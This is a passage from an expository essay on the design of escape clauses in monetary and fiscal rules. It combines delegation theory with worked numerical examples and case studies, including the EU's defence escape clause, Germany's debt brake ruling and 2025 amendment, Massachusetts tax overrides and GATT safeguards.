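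Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, show that under certain conditions the best arrangement under private information is simple, though Canzoneri expected it to be complicated. The law sets a maximum inflation rate, and the central bank chooses freely below it. No one has to verify the bank's reasons, because the maximum is the same whatever they are.

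The benchmark economy in the 2003 working-paper version gives the same ranking of policies as the small model, so the best cap is easy to calculate. In the table, every shock between −2 and +2 is equally likely.

| Temptation k | Best cap on p | Years at the cap | Loss with cap | Loss, rigid rule | Loss, discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 37% | 1.07 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 62% | 2.06 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
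| 1.5 | 0.18 | 82% | 3.51 | 3.58 | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 100% | 5.33 | 5.33 | 8.67 |

As the temptation grows, the cap falls and binds more often. Once k is as large as the largest good shock, the bank should have no discretion. With k = 1, the cap gives a loss of 2.06, the same as Flood and Isard's best mixture of rule and discretion, which no fixed penalty could produce. The best escape clause with a fixed private penalty gives a slightly higher loss of 2.14.

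Athey and colleagues compare the cap with more elaborate schemes, including ones in which a bank that claims an emergency this year gets less freedom next year. Such a scheme can deter false claims, but worse policy next year harms the whole public, not only the bank. They prove that the deterrence isn't worth this harm if three conditions hold. Shocks must be independent from year to year, and a bank facing a worse shock must want more inflation. The third, the monotone hazard condition, restricts the distribution of shocks, ruling out, for example, shocks that come in separate clusters.

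That last condition fails in the example economy, where the shocks are clustered at 0, +4 and −4. The best cap there leaves an average loss of 3.36, compared with 2.71 for an escape clause with a private penalty of 3. The theorem therefore supports a cap where shocks vary gradually in size, but its conditions fail in economies with many quiet years and a few disasters, which are the ones where people usually want an escape clause.

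The result also assumes that nobody ever learns what the bank knew. Athey and colleagues report that in related work by Christopher Sleet, the public gets a signal of the bank's information after the bank acts. If the signal is precise enough, it is better to make the bank's future treatment depend on its record.

Tying central bankers' pay to their policy would work better than any cap. Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that if central bankers care about their pay, the right contract leads them to the ideal policy even when only they see the shock. In the small model, the contract would charge the banker 2k for each point of devaluation and pay the banker the same amount for each point of revaluation. This cancels the temptation to devalue without changing the response to shocks. Athey and colleagues note that such contracts are rare at best, and cite work on why they are hard to set up.

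Amador and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about budgets. In their savings model, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, which for a government means a maximum level of spending. They argue that flexibility has no value for the largest shocks. Suppose the worst possible emergency makes current spending 1.5 times as valuable as normal and β is 0.8. Any government facing a shock above 1.2 then wants to spend more than citizens would want even in the worst emergency, so society loses nothing by holding all these governments to the same limit.

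A minimum-savings rule is the best arrangement if large shocks don't become rare too quickly. With β = 0.9, the density of shocks can fall by up to 11% for each 1% increase in the size of the shock, but with β = 0.5, only up to 3%. If the density falls faster than that somewhere below the point where the minimum binds, a more complicated arrangement does better.

A budget example can be used to compare a cap with the alternatives that follow. A country's need for extra spending, n, lies between 0 and 10. Larger needs are rarer, with the probability density falling in a straight line to zero at 10. Society's loss is the square of the difference between spending and n. The government always wants to spend 2 more than n, and only the government sees n. Without a limit, society loses 4 every year. If spending is fixed at its best single level, 3.33, the average loss is 5.56. The best cap is 6,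 which binds in the 36% of years when n is above 4 and gives an average loss of 3.28 across all years.

### Penalties that waste resources

Economists who study delegation, the problem of letting a better-informed agent choose within limits, call a penalty that benefits nobody "money burning". Paperwork, delay and a damaging public quarrel are everyday examples. Such penalties can give the decision-maker a reason to be honest about whether an emergency is real, but society bears the waste.

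Amador and colleagues found that burning resources can be worthwhile with three possible shocks when the middle one is rare. A government that claims the middle shock has to give up some resources, which discourages false claims, and because the shock rarely occurs, resources are rarely wasted. In a 2013 comment on the paper, Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov showed that burning can also be optimal with only two shocks, and for the highest shocks in the continuous case. The original paper had stated that burning is never needed in either situation.

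In the example economy with clustered shocks, even a wasteful penalty is better than a cap. A penalty of 2.1 that applies only to devaluations and is borne by all of society is enough to prevent false claims in normal years. The government revalues freely after good shocks, and the total loss, including the penalty, is 2.92, compared with 3.36 under the best cap.

Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, find that an organization is more likely to use waste as an incentive when the principal, the party that sets the limits, is more sensitive to the action than the agent is. They think this fits the impression that large organizations are more bureaucratic. They also find that if a minimum wage raises the floor on an agent's pay, the employer may respond with more red tape, leaving the worker no better off and the employer worse off. The same could happen with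 officials whose salary or tenure the law protects. If society can't reduce their pay after a bad override, hearings and reports are among the few penalties left.

*Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives general conditions under which the best contract includes money burning, and other conditions under which a simple cap is best when money burning isn't possible.

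### Sending in someone to check

An outside body might be able to find out, at a cost, whether the emergency is real. Oh and Garfinkel mention that Congress could set up an agency to monitor the central bank and reveal its forecasts, but they leave open the question of why it hasn't.

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study when such checks are worth having. The decision-maker knows more than the principal and always wants a higher action. If a check is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a "threshold with an escape clause". The decision-maker may choose anything up to the threshold without explanation. If it needs an action far enough above the threshold, it can request a check and then take the action the check shows to be right.

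In the budget example, society's largest loss under the best plain cap of 6 is 16, when n is 10. An escape clause for the largest needs is therefore worth adding if a check costs society less than 16. If a check costs 7, the best cap drops to about 4.1, and the government should get a check only when n is above 6.75, which happens in about 11% of years. The average loss, including the cost of the checks, falls from 3.28 to 3.12.

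The escape clause also lets society lower the ordinary limit from 6 to 4.1. A plain cap has to be loose enough to be tolerable in a disaster, which gives the government room to overspend in ordinary years.

If checks are free to the government, it requests one whenever n is above 4.1, because it would rather spend n than be held to the threshold. Most of those checks would cost more than they save. Society could refuse any request when the check finds a need below 6.75, but by then it has paid for the check and knows the need is real, so refusing would do harm and society would want to reverse the refusal. Alternatively, the government could bear a private fee worth about 17.6 to it each time it asks. Governments with smaller needs would then not ask, and the body would never have to reject a claim it had found to be true. So a private override cost helps keep requests down even when the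 checker is perfect.

If a check costs only 1, the threshold drops to about 0.9 and the government needs a check in 65% of years. Checks this frequent are closer to routine budget approval than to an escape clause, but the average loss is only 0.76.

When checks are more expensive, Halac and Yared find that the principal may prefer to check only intermediate actions, letting the decision-maker take a low action or a very high one without a check. Someone with a small need and a moderate bias gains little from an extreme action, so extreme actions need less policing than moderate ones. This arrangement depends on the principal's willingness to enforce outcomes that everyone knows to be inefficient. If the principal can't commit to that, Halac and Yared find that a threshold with an escape clause is always best.

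All this assumes that an audit reveals the truth. Auditors can confirm a flood or a fall in tax revenue much more easily than they can confirm a forecast, and they may learn little if they rely on the government's own data.

### A limit that governments should sometimes break

The arrangements so far rely on someone who can hold the government to its limit. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, the government can spend whatever it likes and obeys a fiscal rule only to avoid a penalty. Penalties have a maximum size and hurt society as well as the government.

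Halac and Yared show that, under a condition on how shocks are distributed, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest feasible penalty for any breach, however small. Society then has to choose between a limit loose enough that the government always obeys it and a tighter one that the government breaks in the worst years, making everyone suffer the penalty.

According to Halac and Yared, a limit so tight that the government breaks it after very bad shocks makes sense only if penalties are weak and such shocks are rare. The reason can be seen in the budget example, where the government breaks the limit when the amount it wants exceeds the limit by more than the square root of the penalty.

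| Largest penalty | Best limit | Years the limit is broken | Average loss | Tightest limit never broken | Its average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.0 | 1.0% | 3.69 | 9 | 3.78 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 0.4% | 3.50 | 8 | 3.57 |
| 25 | 6.7 | 0.1% | 3.35 | 7 | 3.38 |
| 36 | 6.0 | Never | 3.28 | 6 | 3.28 |

If the maximum penalty is 9, a government with the largest need obeys the spending limit only if the limit is at least 9, and a limit that loose restrains spending in only 9% of years. Lowering the limit to 8 improves outcomes in many ordinary years, but the government then breaches it about once a century. If the maximum penalty is 36, society can enforce the best limit, 6, in every year, so it gains nothing from allowing breaches.

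If all needs from 0 to 10 were equally likely, the best limit with a penalty of 9 would be 9, and the government would never break it. Large needs would be so common that any tighter limit would trigger the penalty too often. The gains from allowing breaches are modest here even in the best case, partly because no need can exceed 10.

The designer of this kind of rule expects some breaches and judges them worth the damage, so a breach isn't evidence that the rule has failed. The government must still suffer the full penalty, even if everyone suspects that the emergency was real. If society forgave the breach, governments with smaller needs would break the limit too, because outsiders can't tell the cases apart.

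When no outside authority can penalize a breach, fear of the bad period that follows can deter it instead. In Halac and Yared's dynamic version, a breach leads to temporary overspending, which citizens and government both dislike, before discipline returns. The outcome is less reassuring in Halac and Yared (2012), *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, because a government's private shocks last from one year to the next. A run of bad shocks can push the government to the maximum debt and leave it impoverished in the long run.

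### Asking the voters

Voters could also decide whether an override is justified. In Coate and Milton (2019), *Optimal fiscal limits with overrides*, a politician wants higher taxes than a representative citizen does. The constitution's designer sets a tax limit before the citizen's preferred level is fully known. The politician may exceed the limit if the citizen approves.

The budget example can show how this changes the best limit if n now stands for the amount citizens want to spend. They know n by the time they vote. The politician still wants to spend 2 more than n and makes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending stays at the limit.

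Suppose the limit is 1.7 and voters want to spend 3. They would accept anything up to 4.3, which is as far from 3 as the limit is. The politician therefore proposes 4.3, and voters are no better off than if they had refused. If voters instead want to spend 6, the politician proposes the 8 he wants, and they accept because 1.7 would be much worse. The right to override helps voters only when their needs are well above the limit, because in smaller emergencies the politician takes the whole gain.

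Even so, the override lowers the best limit from 6 to about 1.7 and the average loss from 3.28 to 2.26. The lower limit is best only if votes cost little, because the politician would call one in about two years out of three. If votes were expensive, the limit should be higher.

Voters can do this only because n describes their own wishes. If they had to rely on the politician's account of a banking crisis or a military threat, a vote would be little better than the announcements in Canzoneri's problem.

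Coate and Milton also show that citizens can gain if the constitution limits the overrides themselves. A politician who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can use a very low limit as a threat to get voters to approve a proposal they dislike. In the budget example, if voters could approve spending only up to 6, the politician could no longer propose 8 when voters want 6. The average loss would fall from 2.26 to 1.54.

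A limit also has to rise as the economy grows. In an earlier model, from Coate's *Optimal Fiscal Limits* (2014), a politician again needs voter approval to exceed a spending limit. Limits on spending growth do better in that model than limits that cap spending at a fixed share of the community's income.

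## How do fiscal rules price their escape clauses, and did budgets return to the rule?

A fiscal rule limits how much a government may borrow, spend or tax. Many have written escape clauses, so anyone can compare who may override them, on what grounds and on what terms. Exchange-rate rules rarely stated these conditions.

The European Union's fiscal rules have two escape clauses, one for recessions that hit the whole bloc and one for an emergency in a single country. Massachusetts has limited local property taxes since its voters passed Proposition 2½ in 1980, but a town's voters can approve taxes above the limit.

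| Rule | Trigger | Decider and vote required | Time limit | Repayment duty | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general clause | Severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU | Council of national ministers, by qualified majority, if the Commission recommends it | One year, renewable | None fixed | European Fiscal Board gives an opinion on each extension |
| EU, national clause | Exceptional circumstances outside a country's control with a major impact on its finances | The same, after the country asks | Set case by case; each extension up to one year | None fixed | Commission assesses the request |
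| Germany | Natural disaster or unusual emergency outside the state's control that seriously harms its finances | Majority of all members of the Bundestag | One budget year | Repayment plan, with no maximum length | Constitutional Court, if someone entitled to sue does so |
| Switzerland | Exceptional need for money, such as an event outside the government's control | Majority of all members of each chamber | One budget year | Six years, unless parliament extends it | None |
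| India | Listed events, including war, a farming collapse, a sharp slowdown and structural reforms | Central government, which explains itself to parliament | One year, up to 0.5% of GDP | None fixed | National auditor can review compliance |
| Massachusetts, override | Any reason | Majority of the local board, then of voters | None | None | Voters decide |
| Massachusetts, debt exclusion | A particular loan | Two thirds of the local board, then a majority of voters | Until the town repays the loan | The loan itself | Voters decide |

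A government pays no fine for using any of these provisions, but it must win a vote, sometimes defend the decision in court, and find the money later.

The required vote is often easy to win. Germany and Switzerland require a majority of all members of parliament, not just of those present. This prevents a half-empty chamber from suspending the rule, but a German governing coalition normally has enough seats to do so. In Massachusetts, the people who vote also pay the resulting tax, and they know their own wishes. In Coate and Milton's model, voter approval works best when voters know what they want.

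A Massachusetts override, however, permanently raises a town's property tax limit. Suppose a town collects $20 million in property tax this year. It may collect $20.5 million next year, leaving aside new construction. If voters approve a $1 million override, the limit becomes $21.5 million, and later increases start from there. After ten more years, the town can collect about $1.28 million a year more than it could have without the override. Unlike a debt exclusion, which ends when the loan is repaid, an override is closer to amending the rule for one town than to making a temporary exception.

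A duty to repay deters a government only if repayments start while it is still in office. Germany's parliament first planned to repay its pandemic loans over 20 years, starting in 2023. In 2022 it moved the start to 2028 and the end to 2058. The coalition that made the change expected an election in 2025, so it would not have to make any repayments before then. Switzerland's six-year deadline was stricter, but the pandemic left about 27 billion francs to make up, and parliament extended the deadline to 2035. Neither country needed a constitutional amendment to loosen the terms.

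India's clause has a different weakness, because a government can itself bring about one of the listed grounds, a structural reform with unexpected budget costs. In September 2019 India's government cut corporate tax. The following February it used this ground to raise its deficit target for 2020–21 from 3% to 3.5% of GDP, the largest increase the law allowed. That limit was too lax for a tax cut. Then the pandemic struck, and the limit proved far too tight when the deficit for that year reached 9.2%. In 2017 a government-appointed committee had recommended that an independent fiscal council advise on each use of the clause, but the 2018 law that rewrote the clause did not create one.

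### Four years without the European limits

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact is meant to keep each country's deficit below 3% of GDP and its debt below 60%, or falling towards that level. Its general escape clause dates from 2011. Governments first used it on 23 March 2020, three days after the European Commission proposed doing so.

At that time the clause had no fixed end. In 2021 the Commission said it would decide when to end it mainly by checking whether output had returned to its pre-pandemic level, which it had by the end of that year. In May 2022 the Commission forecast growth of 2.7% for 2022 and 2.3% for 2023, yet it kept the clause in force until the end of 2023, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and high energy prices. The legal trigger was a severe downturn, but the Commission extended the clause because of the risk of one.

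In a 2024 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Overwegingen bij COM(2024)704* (2024), the Commission lists the clause's swift activation among the reasons the euro area recovered so well. The Commission was judging a policy it had itself proposed, and in the same passage it also credits the European Central Bank, new EU funds and the healthy budgets that several countries had in 2019.

The 2024 reform made the general clause harder to prolong. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024), the clause lasts one year, and the Council can extend it by up to a year at a time if the downturn continues. The European Fiscal Board, an advisory panel of economists, must give an opinion on each extension. The Council can ignore that opinion, but the clause now expires unless the Council decides to extend it.

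The reform also changed the rule that governments depart from. Each country now agrees on a four- or five-year path for its net expenditure, which is roughly its spending minus interest payments and whatever it covers by raising taxes. If a country spends more than its path allows, the excess goes into a control account as a debit.

The same regulation includes a national clause for emergencies in a single country. The country must ask for it, and the deviation must not endanger its finances over the medium term. The Council must set a time limit, but the regulation gives no maximum for the first period.

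### Defence spending as an emergency

In March 2025 the Commission invited all member states to use the national escape clause for defence. Russia's war and doubts about American protection had convinced most governments that they needed to rearm quickly. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, saw a risk that rearmament would clash with budget rules that governments had finished rewriting only a year before.

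The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 8 July 2025 Allowing Portugal to deviate* (2025) allows Portugal to exceed its spending path from 2025 to 2028 by as much as its defence spending has risen since 2021 as a share of GDP, up to 1.5% of GDP a year. The excess does not count as a debit in the control account. After 2028, Portugal may still exceed its path, within the same cap, to pay for military equipment ordered by the end of 2028. Statisticians will calculate the exact amounts afterwards from Portugal's actual spending.

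Portugal spent 0.8% of GDP on defence in 2021 and planned to spend 1.3% in 2028. It asked for up to 1.5 points of flexibility but planned to use only half a point. The Commission projected that if Portugal used the full amount, its deficit in 2028 would be 1.2 points of GDP higher than on the agreed path and its debt 2.1 points higher. Portugal would then probably have to cut spending or raise taxes to satisfy the rules again.

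That later adjustment is most of the burden of using the clause. EU law doesn't require a government to win a special majority at home to use it, and the Commission, which assessed the requests, had asked governments to apply. In Halac and Yared's model of costly checks, by contrast, the body that checks emergencies wants few requests.

*Council Recommendations allowing Member States to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2025) lists the fifteen countries approved in the first round: Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. Germany followed later in 2025. Austria received approval on 17 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact* (2026). Spain followed in June.

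In June 2026, when war in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, the Commission widened the clause so that governments could also use it to reduce their dependence on imported fossil fuels. This use is limited to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028, within the existing ceiling of 1.5%. According to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026), nuclear power, electricity grids and renewables qualify, but fossil-fuel subsidies and measures that only cushion high prices do not.

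Italy stayed out while the clause covered only defence. Italy applied on 11 September 2026, and the Commission found that the extra spending would not endanger the country's finances, as Xinhua reported in *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). The Council agreed on 9 November. According to *Clausola salvaguardia Nec Italia* (2026), Italy can use up to 0.6% of GDP a year for defence and energy together in 2027 and 2028. Its entry brought the number of member states using the clause to 19 of 27. Cyprus, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden had not joined.

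Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, noted before Italy's approval that some countries with high debt had either avoided the clause or, like Portugal, used little of it. He suggests that they feared the adjustment after 2028. If so, the prospect of later adjustment most deters the countries with the weakest budgets, as theory predicts. But Greece and Belgium, which both owe more than a year's output, applied in the first round. Italy also changed its mind three months after the scope widened, so some of the earlier reluctance may have been about what the money could be spent on.

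Using the clause can also delay a country's exit from an excessive deficit procedure, the EU's process for correcting deficits above 3% of GDP. Heimberger points out that this can happen to a country such as Austria because defence spending still counts towards the headline deficit.

### The position at the end of 2026

On 24 November 2026 the European Commission assessed the 2027 budget plans of 17 euro-area countries. Eight plans complied with the rules, two risked breaking them and six risked breaking them materially, according to EUbusiness's *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). Bulgaria, which was waiting for a new spending path, received no such verdict.

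These verdicts can be compared with the list of clause users.

| | Complies | At risk of breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the national clause | Estonia, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia | Croatia, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Slovenia |
| Does not use it | Cyprus, France, Ireland | Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands |

Half of the countries that used the clause stayed within their limits, as did half of those that did not use it, even though the clause gave its users up to 1.5% of GDP in extra room for defence. With 16 countries, this comparison could easily miss a real difference, and countries did not choose the clause at random. Bonini (2026), in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole* ("The countries that championed austerity now break the rules"), singles out Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, which had long demanded strictness from others.

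Ten countries were in the excessive deficit procedure. The Commission took no further steps against eight of them for the time being, and recommended that the Council find that Bulgaria and Hungary had not taken effective action. It also prepared a report on the deficits of Germany and Lithuania. Italy was on course to leave the procedure in 2027. The Commission expected Italy's deficit to stay below 3% after allowing for the clause, so the override will help Italy count as having returned to the rule.

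The Commission forecast that the EU's total deficit would rise markedly in 2026 and change little in 2027, and that debt would grow. *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, had said earlier in November that the gaps between countries' borrowing costs were widening and that compliance with the rules was "imperative" for their credibility.

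The threat of fines gives governments little reason to comply. The rules allow a fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months for a euro-area country that ignores the EU's deficit procedure, but no country has paid one for its deficit. In 2016 the Council decided that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their deficits, but set their fines at zero.

### The German debt brake in court

Germany put its debt brake into the constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's deficit to 0.35% of GDP, not counting borrowing made necessary by a recession. In an emergency, a majority of parliament's members can vote to exceed the limit, but they must also adopt a repayment plan, as Waldhoff explains in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*.

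The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, declared an emergency for 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2021 the government did not need all the credit the Bundestag had approved for the pandemic. A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats took office that December. Its supplementary budget for 2021, which became law in February 2022, moved €60 billion of the unused credit into a fund for climate policy.

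The coalition argued that the pandemic had held back private investment and that public money for climate projects would help the economy recover. The opposition Christian Democrats saw this as a way to borrow for ordinary policy under an emergency that was nearly over. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. The Christian Democrats then held 197 of the 736 seats, so they could sue without help from any other party.

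On 15 November 2023 the Court declared the supplementary budget void, as it announced in *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023). It had never ruled on the debt brake before, Müller (2023) notes. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) gives three grounds:

- Emergency borrowing needs a causal link to the emergency. Parliament has some latitude in choosing its response, but must explain the link, and in more detail the longer ago the emergency began.
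- Parliament has to declare the emergency and use the credit in the same budget year. It cannot save up emergency credit for later years.
- A supplementary budget has to pass before the year it covers is over. This one came about seven weeks late.

The Court left the limit of 0.35% and the majority vote as they were, but the judgment made an override considerably harder. A government now needs a new vote and a new justification every year, and it has to expect the opposition to have lawyers examine that justification. The ruling came almost 21 months after the law, and by then the government had built several years of plans around the money.

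The first effect was another override, because the reasoning also cast doubt on loans the government had used to subsidise energy bills in 2023. In December, about two weeks before the year ended, the Bundestag declared an emergency for 2023 too. In *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, urged a return to the debt brake so that Germany would have room to borrow in the next crisis.

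Germany kept to the ordinary limit in 2024, but its governing coalition collapsed that November in a dispute over whether to declare another emergency. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, wanted to declare one because of the war in Ukraine. Christian Lindner, the finance minister and leader of the Free Democrats, refused. Scholz dismissed him, which ended the coalition and led to an early election. Declaring an emergency requires a majority of the Bundestag's members, which a united coalition can easily reach, but any coalition partner can block it by withholding its votes.

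### Was it easier to amend the rule than to keep overriding it?

The Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Within weeks they agreed with the Social Democrats to change it, which required a two-thirds majority in both houses. The far-right AfD and the Left would together hold more than a third of the seats in the newly elected Bundestag, so the outgoing Bundestag voted on the amendment on 18 March. It received 513 votes and needed 489.

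The *Law amending the Basic Law* (2025) took effect on 25 March. Spending above 1% of GDP on defence, civil protection, the intelligence services and some related purposes no longer counts towards the borrowing limit. The amendment also created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate policy outside the limit, and allowed the states together to borrow up to 0.35% of GDP. If Germany spent 3.5% of GDP on defence, it could borrow 2.5% of GDP for defence alone, about seven times the ordinary limit.

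The amendment required more votes than an override, including those of the Greens, who obtained €100 billion of the new fund for climate policy. But it had to be passed only once. Suppose an override costs 3 each year, in the units of the earlier tables, and an amendment costs 20 once. A government that expects to need the exception for seven years or more will prefer the amendment. Amendment had become more attractive because the 2023 judgment made each override more costly and because, by 2025, few people expected the need for higher defence spending to pass within a few years.

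It isn't clear that repeated overrides were still legal. The emergency clause is for unusual events, and a lasting increase in the army's budget is hard to describe as one, so the Court might eventually have blocked them. The government had faced the same problem in 2022, when it wanted €100 billion for the armed forces after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It amended the constitution then too, although it was already using the debt brake's emergency clause that year for other spending. Germany has tended to use overrides for temporary shocks and amendments for needs it expected to last.

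The amendment gives the borrower better terms, with no yearly vote, no court asking for a causal link and, for defence, no repayment plan or end date. Making emergency borrowing harder can therefore persuade a government to replace a temporary exception with a permanent one, if amendment remains possible. The two-thirds requirement limits this risk but did not prevent it.

The domestic change could not alter Germany's EU obligations, so Germany also needed the national escape clause. The Council approved it along with a seven-year adjustment plan, according to StratPost's *EU Council clears Germany's defence spending plans*.

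### Did budgets return?

Budgets in the EU partly returned to the rule. The table gives figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, rounded to whole percentages of GDP. The first year after the general escape clause ended was 2024.

| | Balance 2019 | Balance 2020 | Balance 2024 | Debt 2019 | Debt 2020 | Debt 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | −1 | −7 | −3 | 78 | 90 | 81 |
| Germany | +1 | −4 | −3 | 59 | 68 | 62 |
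| France | −2 | −9 | −6 | 98 | 115 | 113 |
| Italy | −2 | −9 | −3 | 134 | 154 | 135 |
| Portugal | 0 | −6 | +1 | 116 | 134 | 94 |

All these countries had the same clause for the same four years, so its wording can't explain why their debt changed so differently. Portugal ended the period with much less debt than before the pandemic, while France kept nearly all the debt it had added.

Part of the improvement in debt ratios came from the kind of surprise inflation that Barro and Gordon described, rather than from governments returning to the rule. Prices rose much faster in 2021 and 2022 than lenders had expected. If nominal GDP grows by 8% and the government borrows nothing, a debt of 90% of GDP falls to about 83% in one year.

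The record is also mixed outside the EU. India's central government planned a deficit of 4.4% of GDP for 2025–26, less than half the pandemic peak but still well above the old target of 3%. It has since decided to target its debt instead. Switzerland had the best record before the pandemic. Its federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to 97 billion in 2019, even though parliament used the exception in 2008 to put 6 billion francs into the bank UBS. The government recovered that money at a profit the next year. Switzerland is taking much longer to repay its pandemic debt and has extended the deadline.

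The International Monetary Fund (IMF) dataset of fiscal rules since 1985 shows that more than 100 economies had at least one rule by the end of 2021. At least 27 of them were under an activated escape clause in 2020, because the EU's decision covered every member state. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Davoodi and colleagues, 2022), which updated the dataset, describes the widespread use of escape clauses as new in the COVID-19 crisis. It found large deviations from deficit and debt limits in most countries, and its evidence from earlier episodes suggests that such deviations are very hard to reverse. That evidence compares countries before and after they exceeded a limit, so it doesn't show how the same countries would have fared without a clause.

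Guerguil, Mandon and Tapsoba (2017) come closer to such a test in *Flexible Fiscal Rules and Countercyclical Fiscal Policy*. They matched countries that had a certain kind of rule with similar countries that didn't, to see whether governments still spent more in booms and cut back in slumps. Rules that protected investment reduced this pattern. Adding an escape clause made no detectable difference. But their data end before the pandemic, and governments had rarely used the clauses by then, so the clauses had little chance to affect spending.

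Studies of borrowing costs mostly measure the strength of the fiscal rule as a whole. Iara and Wolff, in *Rules and Risk in the Euro Area*, estimated that countries with weak national rules could have cut their interest premium over Germany by up to one percentage point during market stress if they had adopted strong ones. As with the gold standard, sounder politics may explain part of this difference.

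The German amendment allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison. On 5 March 2025, the day after the parties announced their plan, the interest rate on ten-year German government bonds rose by about 0.3 percentage points, an exceptional one-day move. Share prices and the euro also rose, which suggests investors expected more growth and more bonds for sale. If they had mainly feared for Germany's solvency, the euro would more likely have fallen.

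In Massachusetts, 351 cities and towns are subject to the same rule, so researchers can compare places that differ less than countries do. Bradbury, Mayer and Case (2001) found in *Property Tax Limits, Local Fiscal Behavior, and Property Values* that the limit held back spending in some communities between 1990 and 1994, mostly on schools. House prices did better in constrained communities that still increased school spending. Buyers there apparently thought the schools were worth the higher tax, which is evidence that the limit had been too tight in those places. The study provides little evidence about debt, because override votes permit higher taxes but not deficits.

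### Permanent exits or abandoned rules?

Critics of escape clauses say that governments never really give them up, and the EU's record supports this criticism. The general clause applied from 2020 to 2023, and the national clause runs from 2025 to 2028. For the countries in the first round of the national clause, 2024 is the only one of those nine years without an escape clause. The national clause first covered defence and was extended to energy a year later. Its end date has an exception for equipment ordered by 2028 but delivered later.

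The clause's trigger has also widened to cover a lasting increase in defence spending. EU defence spending reached €418 billion in 2025, 20% more than the year before, and the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) projected €454 billion for 2026 and attributed part of the rise to the clause. Governments do not plan to reverse the increase when the war ends. An escape clause can spread the cost of a temporary shock over many years, but when the increase in spending is lasting, it only postpones the decision about which taxes to raise or what other spending to cut. Heimberger expects social spending, about 40% of all government expenditure in the EU, to be the most exposed to cuts after 2028.

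Defenders reply that governments would have abandoned a rigid rule. In 2020, the average EU country would have broken the 3% deficit limit even without spending anything on the pandemic. In the EU, a 1% fall in output worsens the budget balance by roughly half a percent of GDP before any government acts, because tax revenue falls and more people claim benefits. Output fell by about 6%, which would have pushed the average deficit from 0.5% to about 3.5% of GDP.

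The Pact's early history also suggests that a narrow escape clause can lead governments to defy a rule openly and then amend it. The original Pact automatically excused a deficit above 3% only if output fell by at least 2% in a year. France and Germany exceeded the limit for several years from 2002 without such a fall. In November 2003 the ministers refused to take the procedures against them any further, and in 2005 governments rewrote the Pact with easier exceptions. But ministers who judge each other's budgets might have been just as lenient under a wider clause.

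The argument about rigid rules is much weaker for 2025, because no government would have suddenly breached its limits by doing nothing, and each could have raised taxes to pay for at least part of its rearmament. Unlike the earlier clause, the defence clause leaves the limits on all other spending in force. Whether it becomes permanent depends on what the Council does in 2028, when any country can ask for another year if the "exceptional circumstances" persist.

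## Does a higher price for breaking a commitment make people commit more or less?

The price of an override affects who makes a promise as well as who keeps it. In the model of Cukierman and colleagues, governments that doubted they could keep a strong promise preferred not to make one. But a party that worries about its own future behaviour might want the promise that is most expensive to break. The evidence from budgets and exchange rates reveals little about which reaction is more common, because nobody recorded the price. The price is easier to observe in trade agreements, human rights treaties and savings accounts.

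The evidence is mixed. In experiments, savers put more money into accounts that are harder to withdraw from. States seem to promise more when they can easily back out, though the evidence for this is weaker.

### What a safeguard costs

Members of a trade agreement promise to keep their tariffs low. Bown and Crowley (2005) define a safeguard as a temporary tariff or quota that protects a domestic industry from fair foreign competition. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Its Article XIX allowed safeguards when a rise in imports, due to tariff cuts and unforeseen developments, caused or threatened "serious injury" to domestic producers.

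A government that wanted to use the escape clause had to consult the exporting countries and could offer them compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides couldn't agree, the government could go ahead anyway, but the exporters could then raise their own tariffs on a "substantially equivalent" amount of its trade. Either way, some other industry at home lost out, and the government had to answer to that industry.

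Rosendorff and Milner (2001) explain in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* why governments would agree to such a price. In their model, two governments trade year after year, and each faces unpredictable pressure from its own firms to raise tariffs. A government can keep its tariffs low, use the escape clause and pay a price, or cheat. If it cheats, cooperation ends for good.

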